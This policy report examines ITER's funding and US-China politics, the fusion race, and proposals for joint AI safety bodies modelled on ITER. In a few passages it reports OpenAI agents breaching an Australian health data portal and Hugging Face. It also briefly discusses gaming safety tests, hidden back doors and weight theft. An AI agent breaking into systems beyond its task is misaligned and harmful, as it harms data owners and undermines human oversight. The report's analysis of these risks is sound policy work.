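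The senators' main objection was the cost. *DOE Recommends US Stay in ITER* (Ambrose, 2016) reported that the Energy Department's estimate of the American share had reached 4 to 6.5 billion dollars. Ernest Moniz, then energy secretary, advised Congress to stay until the end of the 2018 budget year and then reassess. ITER was scheduled to produce its first plasma in 2025, but his department thought 2028 more realistic. Even on the slower schedule, ITER would need up to 250 million dollars a year, and other large projects would have to wait unless the department's science budget grew faster than inflation.

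Lamar Alexander, the Tennessee senator who chaired the Senate subcommittee for the department's budget, said those other projects were more important. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in Tennessee, manages the American contribution to ITER, but it also wanted a costly upgrade to its neutron source, one of the projects Alexander preferred. ITER's contracts give American politicians a reason to support it, but they have less effect on a politician whose state could get the same money for something else.

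Moniz's strongest argument for staying was that the United States would still owe its share of construction costs if it left, which the department thought could exceed 2 billion dollars. If it left without paying, other countries would probably see it as an unreliable partner for future projects. The Senate never got what it wanted, but each compromise still gave ITER less money than the United States needed to keep up.

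US funding then recovered. Congress added 256 million dollars for ITER through the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, including 66 million in cash for the ITER Organization. In 2024 ITER received 240 million dollars, according to the Department of Energy's *Funding by Congressional Control*.

### The newest cuts

The Trump administration has twice asked Congress to cut US funding for ITER to $77.5 million, for 2026 and for 2027. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, calls ITER "overbudget" and wants to spend the savings on fusion technologies at home. For 2026, Congress instead gave ITER more than twice what Donald Trump had asked for, in a law he signed on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the budget year.

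| Million dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | 200.0 | 170.7 | 77.5 |
| of which cash for the ITER Organization | 56.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partnerships with private companies | 71.2 | 100.0 | 135.0 |
| All fusion research at the Office of Science | 790.0 | 805.7 | 755.3 |

The US budget request for 2027 would cut funding for ITER by 93 million dollars and for the fusion programme as a whole by 50 million, so funding for the rest of the programme would grow. ITER took about 30 percent of the fusion budget from 2020 to 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and would take 10 percent under the 2027 request.

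US cash payments matter more to the ITER Organization than total US spending on the project. In 2024 the United States paid it 61 million euros in cash. If the yearly bill stays near that level and the United States pays nothing for two years, it will owe about 120 million euros. The ITER Organization was already drawing on its reserves in 2024. When money is short, the United States pays its own companies first. Contributing parts made by those companies has kept Congress interested in ITER, but it also makes the cash payments easy to cut.

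Small budgets also postpone the cost. The Department of Energy now puts the American share at 6.5 billion dollars, about three times the top of its 2008 estimate, and expects to finish its deliveries in late 2039. If Congress accepts the 2027 request, about 3.1 billion will be left to pay. That is roughly 260 million a year for twelve years, or 150 million a year if the project never needs its reserve for unforeseen problems. A budget of 77.5 million a year would be too small in either case.

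The department describes the cut as part of a reassessment of how ITER fits into American strategy. It used the same wording in its request for 2026, so the question has been open for more than a year. The evidence for the reassessment includes a report by an American-led team, with several other Members, that assessed ITER's new schedule in 2024. The department still calls ITER a necessary step towards a pilot power plant.

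Congress may reject the new cut too. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 25 for its 2027 energy and water bill (*Committee Approves FY27 Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would raise the budget of the Office of Science, which pays for the US share of ITER, by $125 million, whereas the White House wanted to cut it by $1.1 billion.

### An order that left ITER out

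On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered American agencies to leave 66 international bodies and treaties. The full list, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), includes the UN climate convention and several energy organisations, such as the International Renewable Energy Agency. It does not include ITER or the International Atomic Energy Agency, which holds the ITER treaty.

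The list followed a review of every intergovernmental organisation to which the United States belongs, so officials presumably considered ITER. Trump gave no reasons in the order for individual choices. ITER may have been left off partly because it is a research project with American suppliers, and because the United States would owe most of the money even after leaving. But Trump wrote that he was still reviewing findings, so ITER could appear on a later list.

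### India's late payments

India, like the United States, has paid its cash contributions late. It fell behind in the late 2010s, while Indian factories continued to make the cryostat. It kept its seat and vote because the treaty has no penalty for late payment. By the end of 2024 it had paid slightly more cash than South Korea, so it had evidently made up most of the shortfall.

India and the United States also have fewer of their citizens at the ITER Organization than their shares of the cost would suggest. According to the ITER Organization, its staff at the end of 2024 included 24 Indians, 41 Americans (down from 49 in 2020) and 97 Chinese, the largest group from outside Europe. ITER's staff learn how to put the machine together, which they could not learn from a licence, and far more Chinese engineers than American ones are now learning this.

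### What China supplies

China has signed all fourteen of its procurement arrangements. It is the only supplier of the magnet feeders, the magnet supports and the correction coils, which are smaller magnets that compensate for errors in the main field. It also made almost two thirds of the superconducting cable for the ring-shaped magnets and much of the equipment that converts grid electricity for them, and has delivered its full share of both.

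Other Chinese parts are at an earlier stage. By the end of 2024 China had earned 14 percent of its credit for the feeders and 11 percent for the shield blocks. The central solenoid, the largest American contribution, cannot work without the Chinese feeders, so pushing China out of ITER would put the most expensive US hardware at risk.

Chinese companies also help assemble the reactor. In 2019 the ITER Organization gave one of its main assembly contracts to a consortium led by China Nuclear Power Engineering, a state company. The consortium also included the French firm Framatome and China's two leading fusion institutes, in Hefei and Chengdu. It won another contract in 2024, for the vacuum vessel modules. The ITER Organization pays for this work, so some of the other Members' cash now goes to Chinese state companies.

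### From ITER's magnets to BEST

The same Chinese institutes work for ITER and for China's own programme. The Institute of Plasma Physics in Hefei, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, makes feeders and correction coils for ITER. It also wound one of ITER's ring-shaped magnets on contract for Europe. The institute is now the scientific base for a new tokamak in Hefei, the Burning plasma Experimental Superconducting Tokamak (BEST).

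BEST has a major radius of about 3.6 metres, compared with ITER's 6.2. It will run on deuterium and tritium, and its builders want it to produce more fusion power than the heating power it receives. They began assembling it in 2025, plan to finish in late 2027 and hope to generate some electricity around 2030. If they keep to this schedule, China will be running a tritium-fuelled machine about a decade before ITER starts using tritium.

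It is hard to say how much of this China owes to ITER. The institute in Hefei knew how to build a tokamak with superconducting magnets before it made anything for ITER. Its own, EAST, produced its first plasma in 2006, the year the treaty was signed. The ITER contracts brought the institute large orders, exacting standards, inspection by foreign engineers and a reason to build new workshops. Its engineers would probably have built something like BEST anyway, but perhaps later.

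The treaty allows all of this. Members joined to prepare their industries for the next fusion machine, and China has used ITER for that purpose more directly than most. The United States had the same opportunity, though some Americans complain about how China has used it.

### American limits on work with China

American laws restrict scientific work with China in several ways, but few of them apply to ITER as a whole. The best-known ban, the Wolf Amendment, has since 2011 kept NASA from working directly with Chinese government bodies without special clearance. It does not cover the Energy Department, and it concerns bilateral projects, while ITER has seven Members. The two countries' general science agreement, renewed in December 2024 for five years, now covers only basic research, but ITER has its own treaty and does not depend on that agreement.

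Since 2019 the Energy Department has also forbidden people at its laboratories, such as engineers at Oak Ridge, to join recruitment programmes run by China and some other governments. The rule does not stop an American employee of the ITER Organization from sharing an office with a Chinese colleague, since both work for an international body.

Export controls have more effect, because they apply to American technology wherever it goes. Oak Ridge may send a drawing to France only if the rules allow Chinese and Russian staff to see it, or if the ITER Organization can restrict access, as the treaty permits. ITER's system of separate parts suits rivals because the engineers who connect an American magnet to a Chinese feeder can usually exchange the measurements, loads and test results they need without learning how the other side made its part.

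### The race

Bob Mumgaard heads Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the largest private fusion company in the United States. Asked in April 2026 about the risk of losing the race to China, he said that "it is actively happening" (Semafor, *US top fusion CEO says Washington losing race to China*, 2026). He thinks the United States has funded the basic science well but lags far behind China in paying for the first commercial-scale plants. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, defended funding cuts, saying that AI was making research more efficient and that private money was covering the gap.

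Mumgaard's company would benefit from more public money, so he has a reason to warn of a gap. But others have seen one too. In 2024 Jean Paul Allain, who led the Energy Department's fusion office, estimated that China was spending about 1.5 billion dollars a year on fusion, nearly twice the American programme's budget.

The United States has more private fusion companies than China. In February 2026, a database of the International Atomic Energy Agency listed 66 private fusion projects, of which 35 were in the United States, 15 in Europe and 7 in China, according to the French engineering publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur. Private fusion firms worldwide had attracted almost 10 billion dollars of investment by July 2025, according to the Fusion Industry Association, a trade body. These private-sector figures understate China's effort, because most of its fusion money is public and goes into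 a few large projects.

The United States is trying to use private capital to gain a national lead in fusion. In one Energy Department programme, four companies have raised more than $386 million from investors after an initial federal commitment of $46 million. The department's new Office of Fusion is to build a supply chain "in the U.S. and allied countries", according to the department's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. ITER's supply chain, by contrast, includes China and Russia.

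The dates below are the builders' own targets, and those for SPARC and ARC are as of 2025. SPARC is Commonwealth's test tokamak in Massachusetts, and ARC is the power plant it plans in Virginia.

| Machine | Builder | Target |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | Commonwealth Fusion Systems | More fusion power than heating in 2027 |
| BEST | Chinese institutes and companies | Complete in 2027, some electricity around 2030 |
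| ARC | Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Power for the grid in the early 2030s |
| ITER | Seven Members | Research from 2034, tritium from 2039, tenfold gain around 2044 |
| First Gauss Fusion plant | A German company | One gigawatt around 2045 |

Most of these dates will probably slip. ITER, also a first machine, has fallen far behind schedule, and private companies have reason to promise early dates to impress investors. Still, in February 2026 Helion, another American company, became the first private firm to show measurable fusion of deuterium and tritium, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur. That is a long way from a power plant, but the private machines could be ten years late and still start before ITER's main experiments.

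### Why the rivals are still in ITER

The United States and China can stay in ITER without giving up their own fusion programmes, because the treaty does not limit what Members build at home. Each can run a national tokamak and support private companies while sending parts to France. A Member that left would lose its right to new inventions and its place in the experiments, while its rival kept both.

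Pushing the rival out would also do little to win the fusion race. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' advantage is a newer type of superconducting magnet that allows a much smaller machine, and ITER does not use it. Suppliers can keep their manufacturing secrets from other Members. The information Members must share is mostly physics and the design of a reactor that nobody intends to copy as a power plant.

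ITER's late schedule also reduces the tension, because no government expects its results to decide who sells the first fusion plants. If ITER were due to reach a tenfold energy gain next year, American officials would probably worry much more about China's equal right to the data. But the delay makes ITER's funding easier to cut, because the results will come too late to help a country compete. The White House has reasoned in roughly this way.

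The cost of leaving does more to keep the United States in ITER than it does to keep China, which has shown no public wish to leave. China gains contracts and experience from ITER, which is also one of the few large technical projects where it is an equal of the United States and Europe. The United States has already paid much of its share and seems unsure whether to pay the rest.

### What could end it

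A private or Chinese machine could reach net energy before ITER, meaning more fusion power than the heating that goes into the plasma. That alone might not break up ITER. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California became the first laboratory to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the target, and no Member left. But that facility crushes pellets of fuel. A burning plasma in another tokamak would challenge ITER more directly, because ITER's main scientific purpose is to produce a burning plasma.

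ITER would still be useful. The Department of Energy also wants it to keep a burning plasma going for several hundred to a few thousand seconds, while SPARC's pulses will last only about ten seconds. Members also plan to use ITER to test ways of making tritium. Scientists would consider these good reasons to finish the reactor, but it would be hard to persuade Congress to pay another 3 billion dollars for the second machine to reach a goal.

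SPARC in the United States and BEST in China should both produce results, or visibly fail to, before the end of 2032, the last date on which an ITER Member can give notice and be sure of avoiding the cost of decommissioning. A success in either country would therefore come while leaving was still relatively cheap. If SPARC succeeded, Congress might decide that American companies no longer needed ITER. If BEST succeeded first, Congress might want to move the money it gives ITER to a national programme, or it might be more anxious to keep access to any joint project that includes China.

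Tighter export controls could also weaken the partnership without anyone leaving. If either government decided that fusion was as sensitive as advanced computer chips, it could lawfully hold back drawings, software and parts while remaining a Member. The other Members would have no binding way to object. American parts that ITER still needs, such as much of the cooling system and the plant that processes the reactor's exhaust, would be at risk, as would the Chinese feeders.

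## Which joint AI safety bodies have been proposed or set up?

At the end of 2026 the United States and China have no joint AI safety organisation comparable to ITER. Governments have instead formed two groups, one mostly Western and one led by China, and the United States and China have agreed to hold direct talks.

| Body | Who belongs | What they share | What binds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2024) | Nine countries and the EU | Testing methods and some joint tests | No treaty |
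| China AI Safety and Development Association (2025) | Chinese universities and laboratories | Research, and contacts with foreign experts | No international commitments |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | 29 founding countries | Work on cooperation and global rules | A founding agreement |
| US-China dialogue (2026) | The two governments | Incident warnings and testing practices, both still planned | Leaders' statements |

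### Two separate groups

The members of the international network run government institutes or offices that test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They include four of ITER's seven Members, but not China, India or Russia. The group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government.

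The members mostly share methods. They meet alongside research conferences, in San Diego in 2025 and in Seoul in 2026, and try to agree on how to measure what a model can do. Some pairs of members do more. For example, the British and American institutes jointly tested an OpenAI model before its release in 2024. But no member has to give the others money, equipment or access to a model. The American institute promised in February 2026 to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses it.

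China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, links existing universities and laboratories and is not in the network. China has put more diplomatic effort into the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members signed the agreement there on 16 July 2026. Of these, 22 are African or Asian countries, and the rest include Russia, Brazil and Serbia, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The UN secretary-general attended the signing, but Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that the organisation is outside the UN system.

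*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental body that follows the UN Charter and the principle of "extensive consultation". These principles do not specify what members must contribute or disclose. The organisation has a founding treaty, which the Western network lacks, but the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, is not a member.

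### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. In late September, the two presidents agreed in Washington to add a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" but still uses the term artificial intelligence (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*).

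The White House gave no start date for the incident channel and, according to the Greek site InfoCom, did not define which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then need technical staff to run the channel and a common threshold for warning each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Australia has already reported a similar incident, in which it said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

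On 10 November Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

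Accounts differ on what Trump and Xi settled. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on AI safety, while The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported promises of cooperation but no major breakthrough. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent saying afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. It is unclear whether the round of talks planned for November took place.

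Nothing in the dialogue has the force of a treaty, and it depends heavily on two leaders who get on well. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. ITER also began as a vague summit promise, and its treaty took 21 years.

### One laboratory for advanced AI

Several writers have proposed a "CERN for AI", but they mean different things by it. Wright (2023), in *CERN to CERN for AI Mechanism Mapping*, complained that it was often unclear whether the goal was safer AI or more powerful AI. He warned that the comparison could mislead people into thinking they knew how to set up such an organisation.

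The most ambitious version is a single project that would build the world's most advanced AI. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, sets out a plan for one (Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*). A small but growing coalition of companies and countries would take four steps:

1. Design and build highly secure chips and data centres, so that nobody could steal or tamper with a model.
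2. Work together on safety research and agree on a plan for going further.
3. Develop AI well beyond human abilities.
4. Distribute smaller versions of it around the world.

He gives two reasons for merging the competing projects. The best security and safety experts each help only one company today, and a project far ahead of all others could slow down when a safety problem came up without being overtaken. He admits that the idea has no detailed plan that companies and governments would see as in their interest, and that members might have to keep some methods secret from each other, which could make outsiders trust the project less.

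Brundage mentions ITER only in passing, in a list of possible models that also includes the International Space Station and Intelsat, a satellite consortium that governments founded together. CERN is a less obvious model for a project that includes rivals, because its members are European countries and Israel, and it has never had to keep the United States and China together as members.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a European AI laboratory in *Building CERN for AI*. The first members would be countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, plus partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The laboratory would work on trustworthy AI and strengthen Europe's economy, and might one day advance the most powerful systems. It would be an EU joint undertaking, the same legal form as Fusion for Energy.

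The European laboratory would cost 30 to 35 billion euros over its first three years, more than the ITER Organization's estimate for building the reactor. But Microsoft alone planned to spend 80 billion dollars on infrastructure in 2025. The laboratory would therefore be a smaller competitor in AI, and neither the United States nor China would have given anything up.

### A shared institute for safety research

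In an essay for the London think tank Chatham House, Elliot Jones examines a more modest idea, an institute that would study AI safety and leave the most powerful models to companies. Its supporters include Gary Marcus, an American computer scientist, and Ian Hogarth, who has chaired Britain's AI institute. They want it to produce things companies have little reason to pay for, such as public tests of reliability, auditing tools and data for finding harmful biases. Researchers from countries without large computers could also use its equipment.

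Jones thinks the institute could be running sooner than a physics laboratory, because engineers can add computing equipment in modules over time. The hard part would be getting access to the models. The institute would depend on companies for their newest systems and training data, and a company might refuse to share them for fear that a copy would leak. Safety researchers would also work further from the companies whose systems they study, so they might learn about new dangers later.

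This version fits ITER's record better than a single laboratory does, because Members can cooperate on a project whose results do not determine which of them leads commercially. But ITER's Members supply most of the machine through their own agencies, whereas an AI institute would need resources that governments mostly do not own.

### Inspectors on the nuclear pattern

Other proposals focus on limiting AI and enforcing those limits. Their usual model is the IAEA, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while leaving current, safe uses of AI alone. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that considers human extinction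 from AI a real possibility. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the size of training runs and tracked AI chips to verify compliance.

The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American campaign group, proposed an inspectorate and a joint laboratory. Only countries that made verifiable promises about their computing could import large numbers of chips. A separate "CERN for AI" would carry out the most advanced training in one place and share the models under the inspectorate's supervision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also pairs inspection with joint development, but gives the development work to a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership". China would presumably be inspected without getting a place in the partnership, so it would have little reason to agree.

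### Is a "CERN for AI" a distraction?

Some campaigners for binding limits doubt that a "CERN for AI" would help. They argue that safety suffers mainly from a lack of political will and enforcement, which more research would not fix. In their view, the versions that governments might pay for would add one more laboratory, some way behind the leaders. Merging the leading companies under a common halt could slow the race, but they consider this unrealistic. They want governments to agree on red lines first and then set up inspectors to check compliance.

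Supporters of a joint project answer that rules alone do not make an unsafe technology safe. Brundage's point about scattered expertise would still hold after a treaty, because someone would have to solve the safety problems before the limits could be lifted. A treaty and a joint project are also compatible, as the Future of Life Institute's plan shows. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has called for both a CERN-like project and an IAEA-like monitor.

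The critics are right that the European laboratory would do little to restrain anyone else. Their account of how institutions develop is weaker. They cite nuclear arms control as a case where the agreement came before the inspectors, but governments founded the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. The ozone treaties fit their account better, since governments signed a general convention in 1985 and agreed on specific limits two years later.

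The critics also assume that inspectors would know how to check compliance. Nobody has yet shown that an inspector can reliably measure how much computing a rival used to train a model without learning the rival's secrets. An inspectorate would need research on how to do this, and rivals would be more likely to trust the methods if they had developed them together.

### Which safety topics rivals could share

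*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines where joint work would be least dangerous, based on four risks. Joint work could make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or let a hostile partner plant a hidden flaw or misuse shared equipment.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Their judgement |
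|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing a training run used | Inspectors see a data centre's hardware and security | Easier |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments use the standards to favour their own firms | Easier |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner repurposes it or tampers with it | Harder |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks | Testing techniques also improve models or reveal secrets | Harder |

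Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it can be limited to checking claims the other side has already made. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members could fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Partners could still hide a back door in a jointly built checking tool, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing its code and paying outsiders to find faults. Working together on protocols is safer still, since the partners write down what they already know.

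Evaluations are harder because a good test has to draw out everything a model can do. Telling a model to "think step by step" once improved its results on many tasks, and some developers built the instruction into their products. A hostile government could also use a shared test of dangerous abilities to see how close it was to achieving them. Tests for false or biased answers carry less risk, as does research into whether tests are reliable.

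A shared cluster has become harder to arrange since the paper came out, because Chinese researchers would probably use it remotely and American rules now restrict remote access to some of the chips it would need.

Bucknall and colleagues cite ITER as an example of rivals pooling resources when a technology costs more than any one of them can afford. They add in a footnote that ITER is nine years behind schedule and that private fusion companies may overtake it. This reason is weaker in AI, where individual companies already pay for the largest projects. A better reason to cooperate on AI is that an accident in one country could harm another. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too.

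The paper is limited because it weighs the risks of cooperation but not the benefits, and none of its authors lists a Chinese institution. American and Chinese scientists already work together, and since 2017 China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers.

Later work reaches similar conclusions with a somewhat longer list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from a meeting of scientists from several regions, recommends that competitors share some verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. It compares this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but exchange safety information. The comparison is hopeful, because regulators can ground both manufacturers' aircraft and no international AI body has such a power.

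Governments have not begun with the areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider easier. The Western network concentrates on evaluations, which the researchers consider one of the harder areas, although its members are mostly allies and run less risk. The planned US-China exchange on testing models before release would also cover evaluations, but between rivals. The incident channel is a better starting point because it mainly needs a shared definition of an incident and a list of what to report.

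## Which of ITER's features would carry over to an AI safety body?

Writers on AI governance usually cite ITER for its size. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) groups it with CERN and the International Space Station as projects whose fixed costs exceed the budgets of universities and even of some countries. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) proposes an "AI Safety Project" modelled on ITER and CERN, with large computing power, its own engineers and access to companies' models. These writers pay less attention to the rules that hold ITER's Members together, so most judgements below about particular rules are inferences from ITER's record.

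An AI safety body would not have to copy all of ITER, so it makes sense to examine ITER one mechanism at a time, as Wright did with CERN. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, describes several proposals that combine functions from different institutions. How much an AI safety body could borrow depends on how closely AI resembles fusion, and the two differ in at least four ways.

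### Where AI is unlike fusion

**Members could copy the results.** A Member that took its piece of ITER home would have 440 tonnes of steel it couldn't use. An AI safety body would mostly produce tests, software and research findings, which a member could copy in minutes before leaving. Copying is also the main security risk. Ho and colleagues warn that researchers with access to an advanced model might copy its weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it, or use its answers to build an imitation.

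However, safety findings go out of date, so a member that left with today's tests would not have the tests for next year's models. It could also do little harm with most of the tests it took, since a rival that tests its models properly is less dangerous to everyone. ITER's inventions are easy to copy too, and a departing Member keeps its licences to them, but it loses its place in future experiments. This argument does not apply to model weights, so a body that includes rivals should not hold any.

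A comment on the forum post *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* suggests something close to ITER's physical tie. Each founding member would hold an encrypted part of a model's weights, so presumably none could run the model alone. But the members would first have to build a model together, and the United States and China show no sign of wanting to do so.

**AI develops much faster than fusion.** ITER began with a summit in 1985 and plans its first tritium experiments for 2039. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that the leading AI models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. If an AI safety body took as long to set up as ITER, the systems it was designed for would be out of use before it started work.

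A treaty can leave room for change if it contains only the rules that change slowly. The ITER Agreement takes its general design from the engineers' 2001 report but lets the Council supplement that design by weighted vote. The signatories also began applying the treaty on the day they signed it. An AI safety body could do both, and its treaty could have a short initial term. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a research note about who should govern the first AGI project, recommends an openly temporary arrangement with a time limit.

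The speed of AI development would also limit what members share, however well the agreement is drafted. ITER's results come late enough to be fairly easy to share with a rival, but AI companies compete with this year's models, so their governments would agree to share much less.

Governments own or pay for most of what goes into ITER, but the most capable AI systems belong to companies, so the governments in an AI safety body could not promise access to them. The law could require companies to share information, and Chatham House points to aerospace, where safety rules already do. It also worries that large companies could come to dominate a public AI institute.

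ITER's parts also come from companies, and the Domestic Agencies write the treaty's terms into their contracts. But ITER's suppliers are paid for their work, while an AI company would be risking its most valuable asset for a small contract or none. According to Ho and colleagues, researchers can develop tests and look for ways to make a model misbehave without seeing its weights, by sending it questions through an interface. Research into a model's inner workings does need the weights, but older and less sensitive models may be good enough. A government could require this more limited access by law or make it a condition of public contracts, though it might have to overcome strong lobbying.

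**Safety research can make AI more powerful.** ITER's Members all want fusion to work better, so they welcome unexpected improvements, but an unexpected improvement in AI might help a rival. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. This makes models safer and also better at their tasks.

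Experts disagree about how cautious to be. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and work on risk management and incident reporting. Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) goes further, arguing that Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Nobody can measure either effect that precisely, and the two governments would probably disagree about the ratio, but weighing safety gains against capability gains is a reasonable way to think about what to share.

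Sheehan's position is more persuasive if the members choose their topics well. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could share software for running tests without sharing the techniques that bring out a model's full abilities. They also see less risk in joint work on whether monitoring systems catch a misbehaving model. Useful knowledge may also flow towards the United States. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the break-in.

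### Membership without expulsion

The lack of an expulsion clause is a large part of why Russia is still in ITER. Chatham House sees an advantage in CERN's structure, in which each country has one vote and the council decides by simple majority. It cites the council's suspension of Russia's observer status in 2022 as an example of the protection this structure gives.

That works among allies, but in a body made up of the United States, China and the EU, a simple majority would let the United States and the EU remove China whenever they agreed. China would probably not join on those terms, and the United States would not accept the same risk from China and the EU. Some proposals avoid the problem by leaving rivals out. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* prefers a coalition of democracies, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which discusses safety research "akin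 to CERN or ITER", calls for careful limits on membership. Such a body might be safer, but it would not include rival powers, which is what makes ITER interesting.

If members can't expel each other, they have to design the body on the assumption that any of them might turn hostile. It should hold nothing that would be dangerous in the hands of its least trustworthy member. It also needs a way to suspend a member's access to new material without ending its membership, which FAIR's partners had to improvise in 2022. A rule against expulsion would therefore suit a body that writes standards, defines incidents or publishes tests, but would be reckless in one that kept model weights or detailed tests for biological weapons.

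### Costly withdrawal

An ITER Member could not leave for the first ten years, and one that leaves now still owes its full share of construction. This deters withdrawal because the debt is large and the machine needs the parts that Members supply.

An AI safety body would have no such debt to enforce, because it would spend most of its money year by year on staff and computing, and few governments would commit for ten years in a field that changes within months. Sheehan doubts that the United States and China could currently agree on anything binding "with real teeth". He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and uses talks to learn what the other is doing.

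An earlier understanding between the US and China on limiting the role of AI offers some precedent for this. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement but not whether to follow the policy, which each had already decided was a good idea.

ITER before 2006, when the partners committed to only one stage at a time, may be a better model here than ITER since. An AI safety body could run for three years at a time and ask each member to pay a year's contribution in advance. A member that left early would lose that payment and any results it had not yet received. Because this penalty is mild, it would discourage withdrawal much less than ITER's rules do.

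### Payment in kind

ITER's Members contribute largely by supplying parts, which lets them spend public money at home and makes each Member hard to replace. AI institutes already do something similar on a small scale. Bucknall and colleagues report that in a pilot exercise, the international network of institutes ran its tests on Inspect, which Britain's institute developed, and Moonshot, which comes from Singapore.

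An AI safety body could accept tests, computing time and staff as contributions, but it would need a different unit of account from ITER's. ITER fixes the value of a magnet in advance and adjusts it for consumer prices, which works because a magnet made in 2015 is still useful in 2034. The cost of a given amount of computing tends to fall, so a member that owed a fixed number of hours on a chip could meet its obligation with older and cheaper machines every year. The body could avoid this by crediting members for finished jobs, such as running an agreed set of tests on an agreed model, and revising the values annually.

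In-kind contributions would do less to keep members in an AI safety body than they do in ITER. Several countries can write a test or supply computing time, so if one member left, the others wouldn't have to wait years for a replacement. These contributions would also create few jobs for politicians to defend. Access to a country's own models would be harder to replace, because nobody can test a company's unreleased system without that company's help.

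### Tiered licences and trade secrets

ITER's licensing rules are probably its most useful lesson for AI. Members share what ITER calls Generated Intellectual Property, while suppliers keep their trade secrets. An AI safety body could divide its material in much the same way, with members sharing jointly developed tests and companies keeping their model weights.

An AI safety body would have to change ITER's pricing. ITER's licences cost money for commercial use, but the companies that build AI are the ones that most need to use safety tests. Charging them would discourage that use, so they should get the tests for free too. Ho and colleagues suggest that a project could still license its commercially valuable by-products to members at an affordable price, as a reason to join.

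Training a model on the questions in a safety test raises its score without making the model safer. An AI safety body would therefore have to keep some questions secret from everyone who builds models, including companies in its own member countries, a rule ITER never needed.

An AI safety body would also have to treat secrets more strictly than ITER does. The ITER Organization can hold suppliers' secrets because it can pay for the damage if it misuses them. No AI safety body could pay for the damage from leaked weights, so it should use models only through an interface and never receive a copy of the weights. For research that needs more access, Brundage suggests dividing the secrets among partners to limit the damage that one leaker or defector could do.

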